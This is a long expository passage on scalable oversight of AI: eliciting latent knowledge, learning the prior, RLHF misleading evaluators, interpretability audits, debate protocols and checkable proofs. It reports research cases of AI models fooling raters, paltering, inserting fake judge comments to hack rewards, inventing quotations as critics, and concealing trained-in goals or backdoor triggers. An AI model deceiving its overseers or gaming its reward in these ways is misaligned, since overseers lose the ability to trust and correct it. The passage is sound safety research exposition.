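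A model may also be unable to explain how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. An overseer is less likely to notice a fluent but wrong explanation like this than the absence of one, as with Polanyi's cyclist, who could not explain how he stayed upright.

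Overseers can do things with a model that the director cannot do with his nurse. A forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time needed 150 predictions to prove it, which would take twelve years at one a month. Overseers can test a model on 150 old questions in minutes, provided that someone knows the answers and that the training data did not include them. Researchers can change one detail in a patient's record and see whether the model's answer changes, which would help them distinguish between rival explanations of its judgement. They can also retrain the model and examine the computations inside it.

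Agreement among a thousand copies of a model is no better evidence than one copy's answer, because the copies would also agree if they were wrong. Overseers can test the model only on questions whose answers are known, but they most need its help with questions that nobody else can answer.

### Writing down what the records teach

Ordinary training fits a network to past cases and then applies it to new ones. If the new cases differ from the old, the answers depend on tendencies of the network that nobody chose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an alternative in *Learning the prior* (2020). A computer searches for a background text, Z, that people find plausible and that helps them to predict the past cases. People then use the text to judge new cases. The search looks for the Z that maximises

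log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability a person assigns to the text Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability someone would assign to y, the actual outcome of case x, if they took Z as true. The sum covers every past case.

Suppose a hospital's records show that the nurse treated 200 patients with her fold and none developed the infection. Her colleagues treated 210 with the usual fold, and ten did. Everyone accepts from other hospitals' figures that one in 21 patients treated with the usual fold gets infected. The table gives scores for three background texts, calculated with natural logarithms and invented prior probabilities.

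| Background text | Log prior | Fit to the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's fold makes no difference | 0 | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| The nurse's fold prevents the infection | −6.9 | −40.2 | −47.1 |
| Ten named patients were bound to be infected | −20.7 | 0 | −20.7 |

The second text scores about 2.9 higher than the first, which corresponds to the same 17 to 1 odds that the nurse should have reached after 200 patients. A person saw one record at a time and said how likely the outcome was if the text was true, and a computer added up the results, so nobody had to weigh all 200 patients at once. With billions of records, a model that had learned to imitate the person would make most of the predictions.

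The third text shows why the prior matters. It lists the patients who got infected, so it fits the records perfectly but is useless for new patients. In the table, a person gives it a prior of one in a billion, and it still ends up by far the most probable. The second text would be more probable only if the person gave the third a prior of less than about one in 300 billion billion, and people have little intuition for probabilities that small.

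Slight caution also changes the result. If the person assumes that the fold prevents infection, but says "99 per cent" instead of "certain" for each of the nurse's patients, the odds in favour of the text that says it prevents infection fall from 17 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. At 98 per cent, the odds favour the text that says the fold makes no difference.

Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers and answers the rest. People generalize from the old data to the new situation, and the network only has to answer questions of the same kind as those in the sample. When discussing the proposal, Christiano granted that this controls only the average quality of the answers. The network could still fail badly in cases too rare for the sample to include.

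He saw two larger problems. Finding Z might be much harder than fitting a network to the data. The predictions would also be no better than those of a person who had read a few pages of background, and worse than those of someone who had worked with such cases for years. He suggested that Z could instead be a library. Nobody would have to read it all, because two AI systems could debate what it implied about each case and quote the relevant passages.

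About a year later, Christiano had become less optimistic, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts. To compete with an ordinary network, people using Z need access to everything the network learned from the data, and the network's weights are already a compressed version of that. Christiano wrote in a comment that Z would probably have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", and he expected it to be roughly as large as the weights. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Z would then fill about 810 million pages at 500 numbers a page, and a person who read them all might still not know what they implied about a single patient.

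Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, also thought it likely in 2022 that Z would end up as the weights. Beth Barnes has compared the proposal with training a network first and then translating what it has learned into a form that people can understand. Learning the prior was meant to avoid this translation by searching directly among texts that people can read, but if Christiano and Irving are right, it does not avoid much of it.

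### Answering as the overseer would

An overseer who cannot read a model's weights might train the model to answer questions about what it has learned. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this may not work. They call information latent when a model has learned it and uses it but does not report it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine to people, but the system could hardly have predicted it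 without representing the picture somewhere in its computations.

The obvious remedy is to add a component, called the reporter, that has access to those computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases the person is right, so the two give the same answers. Their answers differ when the video fools the person, but in those cases nobody can supply correct answers to train on.

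Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 simple cases and get ten wrong. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it makes the same ten mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that rated new nurses by how often their reports agreed with the director's own reading of the charts would give its highest rating to the nurse who had learned to read charts as he does.

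Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better training answers and found a counterexample to each. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

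AI assistants could teach people the physics. But training a network to make good predictions may take far less computing than finding explanations people can understand, so teaching them enough to catch up might be impractical. People could also adopt the best available account of the world, as in *Learning the prior*. That account might predict the video perfectly but contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which would leave people no better able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

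The centre later awarded prizes for new proposals, some of which would reward reporters whose answers varied more or were more sensitive to what was going on inside the system. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could satisfy such a rule without being truthful, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person watching the video would think possible. Its answers would vary but contain no information about the thief.

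These counterexamples all come from a deliberately strict method, in which a proposal fails if anyone can describe one plausible case that defeats it. They show that a reporter can do well in training without being truthful, but not how often training would produce such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which kind of reporter would result, though they think translation might come naturally, since the system has already worked out what is happening. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Christiano's earlier argument that answering as people expect may be the simpler policy to learn, because it involves only things people can check.

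### Allowing for what the overseer believed

A model of what people believe can also help overseers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball. People watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating, so the system learned to hover. If the designers had known what those people believed, they could have treated the rating as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

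In their theory, a rating is the sum of the values a person places on the features of the behaviour, each multiplied by how strongly the person believes that the feature is present. Suppose that grasping is worth a and hovering is worth b. One video leaves the viewer 80 per cent sure of a grasp, and he rates it 8. Another leaves him 50 per cent sure, and he rates it 5. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 8
0.5a + 0.5b = 5

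The solution is a = 10 and b = 0, so the designers learn that hovering is worthless even if the hand was hovering in both videos. They could not have determined a and b separately from the first video alone. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about what they observe cover enough combinations of features.

So far this is only theory, and it requires knowing what the viewer believed. If he was 90 per cent sure of a grasp in the first video, he would have rated it 9, and designers who assumed he was 80 per cent sure would wrongly conclude that a was 11.7 and b was −1.7. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of beliefs is enough under some conditions, and suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models. The director's problem would be harder, because he has no opinion about dressing folds, so a model of his beliefs would not reveal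 that he was missing anything.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

Some of what a model has learned may not reach people because the model cannot put it into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a topic, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques of those flaws. A single model learned all these tasks, so whatever helped it detect a flaw was also available when it wrote a critique.

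To compare detecting with explaining, they had a model write two answers to each question. They first kept the answer that the model itself rated less likely to be flawed. Then they chose again, this time keeping the answer whose critique people found less serious. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model can detect flaws that it does not explain. For example, if half of all answers are sound, picking at random gives a sound answer 50 per cent of the time and a perfect judge gives one 75 per cent of the time. If a model's own ratings reached 65 per cent and its critiques 60 per cent, the gap would be five points. (These percentages are invented.)

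Saunders and colleagues found that, in summarising and in a logic puzzle, models were better at recognising flawed answers than at pointing out the flaws in written critiques. The critiques did better than the models' direct judgements in adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between recognising flaws and pointing them out stayed about the same size as the models became more capable.

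The gap in summarising may have causes other than unspoken insight. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it. People in the study also missed many flaws, so their verdicts are an uncertain standard. When writers had hidden a flaw in a deliberately misleading summary, other people found it 27 per cent of the time by themselves and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques. The logic puzzle has no such uncertainty, because a program can check the answers.

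These models date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones, so the gap may now be much larger or smaller. The comparison is still useful because it separates what a model has learned from what it can explain, which is all that an overseer who reads only critiques can see.

### Training on approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these ratings, and developers then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. This rewards answers that look right to people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to spot.

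The researchers used programming problems and questions about long stories, where the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes for each story question. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences among chatbot answers and the other on judgements of this particular task. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

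| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of correct answers barely changed. The story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people ran. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's attempt, whose errors people had easily caught. The students spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

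A later attempt to repeat the story experiment weakens this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the stories short during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so the language model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not have identified a correct answer.

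Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three original settings, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full story. Training on the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They made several changes at once and did not repeat the tests with people. When they restored the original gap in information but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

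The original measurements of human error still stand, but they seem to show something narrower than the paper's title suggests. A model that lacked the relevant facts became more persuasive when it was trained to please a judge who also lacked them. This is a fair warning about judges with a large competence gap, but it is not evidence that a model had the right answer and learned to give people a wrong one. The programming result may hold up better, but the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs.

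*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the proportion of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a test based on a marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. Overseers would not detect paltering by checking whether each sentence is true.

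### Reading the network directly

If a model's words are incomplete or shaped to win approval, researchers can try to read its knowledge from its internal activity. They then need a way to check that they have read it correctly.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity, which they called concepts, that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then play better in new positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to discard concepts that people probably already had.

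Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying the moves AlphaZero would have played, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts. They learned much as an apprentice does, since nobody had put the concepts into words for them.

The correct solution was the one AlphaZero chose, which is a reasonable standard in chess because its games show its strength. But only four players took part, and some of their gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. They were also among the people best prepared to learn from AlphaZero. A casual player shown the same positions might have learned nothing, just as the director might learn nothing from watching the nurse for an afternoon.

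Researchers can seldom check a language model's answers against a clear result, such as a won game, so they often set up tests whose answers they already know. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings, and hardly ever claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. So a model can sometimes report on its own internal state, but its failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

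Researchers can plant a goal in a model as well as a concept. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a similar model so that others can compare investigation methods on a model whose goal is known.

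A method that finds planted truths may still miss what a model has learned by itself. Earlier researchers used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe rated the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on a programming model they had trained with RLHF, and it did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

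The probe may have missed information that was there, or the model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. The model with the trigger had to detect the trigger to behave as it did, so that information was certainly there to find. An ordinary model that writes a bad program may simply have made a mistake. Before concluding that the probe missed something, researchers would need separate evidence that the model had the information, such as correct predictions of which tests its own program would fail.

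## Overseeing AI through debate, critique and proof

Overseers who cannot read a model's knowledge from its network can still ask the model for an answer and check it. This helps if checking an answer takes less skill than producing one, as it often does. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, although finding those two factors takes much longer. Some researchers hope to check AI work on much harder problems this way, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

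### Buying work that the buyer could not do

John Wentworth, who argued that a king could not buy protection from smallpox, also argues against outsourcing alignment research to AI. He thinks outsourcing goes wrong by default when the client could not have done each piece of the work himself. For example, his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple customer-tracking app and got a mess. Wentworth makes exceptions for standardised products and for work that only has to look good to other non-experts.

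Wentworth's critics reply that people often buy work they could not do themselves. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and nobody could design a whole modern aircraft. They add that Wentworth's uncle could see, without reading any code, that his app was slow and buggy. Wentworth answers that his uncle had no way to pick out a competent programmer beforehand, and could not afford to pay one programmer after another for a finished app until he found a good one. Wentworth also suspects that Boeing's aircraft are far worse than they could be, in ways passengers would not notice.

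One critic points out that President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to offer a prize for landing astronauts on the moon, because anyone could see whether they came back. Wentworth and this critic largely agree that alignment research has no such test yet, and that bad proposals can look convincing. Another critic expects AI researchers to judge a model's ideas much as they judge papers from other laboratories. These researchers have far more absorptive capacity than the king had, but this helps only while the ideas stay fairly close to what they already know. For less familiar ideas, they would need a test that works for people who could not have produced the idea, and debate is an attempt to build one.

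### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system sees the same question and states an answer. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it play this game against itself. Once trained, the model could answer questions without a debate.

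Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or the weather, because each debater raises only the strongest point available. The exchange is therefore short, although a full comparison would branch into a huge number of arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still count the score at the end and see who won.

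Debate can settle questions that the judge could never work through alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false. He picks a false one and asks her to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check her sums and test that number.

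Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single answer can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, who are allowed unlimited computing power, the same judge can handle the class PSPACE, which is believed but not proved to be much larger. PSPACE includes every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

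Whether debate works with real debaters and judges depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time without a debate, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, which they could not fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

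Economists had already studied competition between people who want to influence a decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assumed that these people know the facts and can prove them, so they can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A buyer facing a single seller can assume the worst about whatever she withholds, but only if he knows what she might be withholding. A naive buyer does not know this, but competition can protect him. If, for every wrong decision he might make, someone would gain from moving him to the right one, that person will show him the facts that change his mind.

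This would help the hospital director, who did not know enough to ask his nurse how she folds dressings. Someone who gained from better dressings would tell him about the fold. But the result requires proof that he can recognise, and the nurse has only her experience. AI debaters can also lie, so the judge depends on each to expose the other's lies.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he always knew which half contained the false count. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the honest debater does not know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions, and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater who exploited an ambiguous word had to answer questions about what he meant by it. They found no remedy for arguments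 whose error the honest debater cannot locate, which they call obfuscated arguments.

A dishonest debater builds such an argument from claims that are probably true if his answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that each claim supports his answer, then supports the claim itself with others of the same kind. If his answer is wrong, the resulting long argument contains false steps, but neither he nor his opponent knows which.

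Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false step. A sound argument always passes this test, so passing it multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which is weaker evidence than one of the nurse's patients provides.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but she cannot say which without learning something about the factors. She can offer her own proof that the number has factors, and he can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think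 this particular trick would work in practice, because she could show the judge that her proof is much easier to check than his. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates.

An honest debater could try to convince the judge that her opponent would have found any flaw in her argument. She may be right, but know it only from "an intuition based on seeing many examples", which she cannot convey in a debate. Barnes and Christiano think this difficulty is common, because experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. Debate is meant to check reasoning in steps, but much of the knowledge held by people and stored in models comes from generalising over data.

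Citing cases does not solve this. Suppose the nurse debates a colleague who defends the usual fold. She describes a patient who healed cleanly, and he correctly replies that 20 in 21 patients do so anyway. She has no better patient to describe, because each of her 200 cases is equally weak evidence. So she cannot supply the single deciding point that the debate is supposed to reach.

If the hospital had recorded every fold, the nurse could treat her cases like the primes. She would claim 200 patients and no infections, and her opponent would have to say which half she had miscounted. A debate can settle a large count if someone can look up each item. It helps much less if no records exist, or if the debaters disagree about whether the disinfectant explains all the cases. A language model is often closer to the nurse's actual position, since it usually has no list of the examples it learned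 from.

Records can also give both debaters real cases to quote. Suppose again that an outcome occurs in 42 per cent of cases if a conclusion is true and in 40 per cent if it is false. If the conclusion is true, about 5,040 of 12,000 cases will count slightly in its favour and 6,960 slightly against it, so the honest debater's opponent will have more cases to quote than she does.

### Estimating where the error might be

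A newer protocol does not require the honest debater to locate the flaw in an argument. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a probability that it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim. An estimator facing a 1,000-step argument only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, even if it does not know which step is false.

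Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions about stability. Roughly, the main conclusion must not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A conclusion that needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true fails this condition, because if each step is 99.9 per cent likely instead of certain, the probability that all are true falls to 37 per cent.

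Evidence from many weak cases can be just as unstable. The nurse's 200 patients led to odds of 17 to 1 in favour of her fold because each multiplied the odds by 1.05. If the right figure were 1.03, the odds would be nearly 3 to 1 against it. Nobody is likely to estimate the effect of a single case that precisely. The prover also has to state smaller claims that a person can eventually judge, which someone with tacit knowledge may be unable to do. So the guarantee probably does not cover the nurse's knowledge, although it may cover many long arguments that people can state in full.

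### What debate does for the judge

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments that withheld a text from the judge. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read and quote a passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, right or wrong. But these judges lacked information rather than competence, since they could understand a quotation once they saw it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks with no hidden text, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

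For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological developments that judges were unlikely to know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each question, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn. People recruited online chose between two statements, read the debate and chose again. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

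| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it may overstate what people learned. They began below 50 per cent, so forgetting their first answers and guessing again would have raised their score to about 50 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to confidently distinguish a final score of 57.6 per cent from guessing.

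In the third row, people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to the new question, but the gain was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), so the evidence for this is weak.

People who were more confident after the debate were more often correct. In the combined data from debate and group discussion, 61 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those made by people who said they were at least 75 per cent sure. Pooling judgements also helped, and groups whose members' votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3 per cent after debate. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves before the final answer did not further improve accuracy.

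Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma became significantly worse, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a false belief about the topic in their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13.1 per cent right before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it. With a true belief, it improved from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. The debates seem to have strengthened whatever belief the model started with, although Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered from false beliefs more often after a debate.

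### Letting the advisers settle it

In AI debate, a model that realises it is wrong is not supposed to admit it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested whether weak judges do better when the models advising them may change their minds. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models and kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer.

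The judges were much weaker models, which averaged 19.6 per cent correct by themselves. They reached 49.2 per cent after a debate and 62.1 per cent after disagreement resolution. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent. Even when the judges were given two reports from advisers that never interacted, they scored 57.0 per cent, which was better than after a debate.

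With one pair of advisers, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but fell about three points behind debate for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues left the other pair out of this comparison because its judges hardly differed in ability.

Weak judges benefited because the advisers nearly always ended up agreeing, which left little to judge. One judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, including cases where that answer was wrong. If the judge had always followed the more accurate adviser's first answer, it would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the discussions achieved, but it had no way to identify that adviser. Disagreement resolution is therefore unreliable when advisers make the same mistakes, as is any agreement between experts. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are broadly honest, but two dishonest advisers could agree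 on a falsehood.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

Debate could also produce reward labels, which are verdicts on a model's answers that developers use to train it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurate such labels are. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. In the debates, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. A program could determine whether each answer was actually correct by testing the code or comparing the puzzle answer with the known solution.

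The table shows how much the critic improved the labels, on a 100-point score that weights right and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a review of cases where its verdict was correct.

| Strong model / judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
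| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

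Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts, so one answer, one critique and one verdict may be enough for labelling. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. But a critic's counterexample helps only if the judge can try it.

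### Training against a judge that the model can fool

Accurate labels stop being accurate if the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Training on approval from people or from another AI system can fail in this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the rewards. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that was not updated during training.

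In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong and was rewarded with the share of unfavourable votes. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

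Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

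Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without it. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and training on the answers. Holding the peak is probably more useful than raising it, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop ordinary training.

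The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver one reply made the weakened judge more reliable and brought the model's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply.

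In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested knowing an answer separately from getting a judge to accept it. The critic learned to label solutions accurately when they trained it to do so with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they used the same key to reward it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The critic's difficulty resembles the nurse's with the director, even though mathematical errors are much easier to point out than the cause of an infection.

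All of this concerns math problems with short final answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no clear answer, judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

### Proofs that a program can check

Some claims can be tested without relying on persuasion. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can accept a model's claim from such tests alone, without knowing how the model reached it. They require each test to have a known chance of rejecting a false claim, whatever the model says.

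One of their examples is a matrix product. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a result, a computer can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the outcomes, which takes about three million. A wrong result fails this check at least half the time, wherever the mistake is, so its chance of passing five such checks is at most 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. A false step in an obfuscated argument is much harder to catch, because a random check finds it only if it examines that step.

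A person who carries out the checks may also make mistakes. Suppose she performs each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes a true claim fail. A true claim then passes five checks 90 per cent of the time, but 20 checks only 67 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks that catches most false claims without rejecting too many true ones, though such a number does not always exist.

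A proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, avoids this compromise. A proof with a million steps can be trusted as much as one with ten. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI warned that results without such a formal proof could contain errors.

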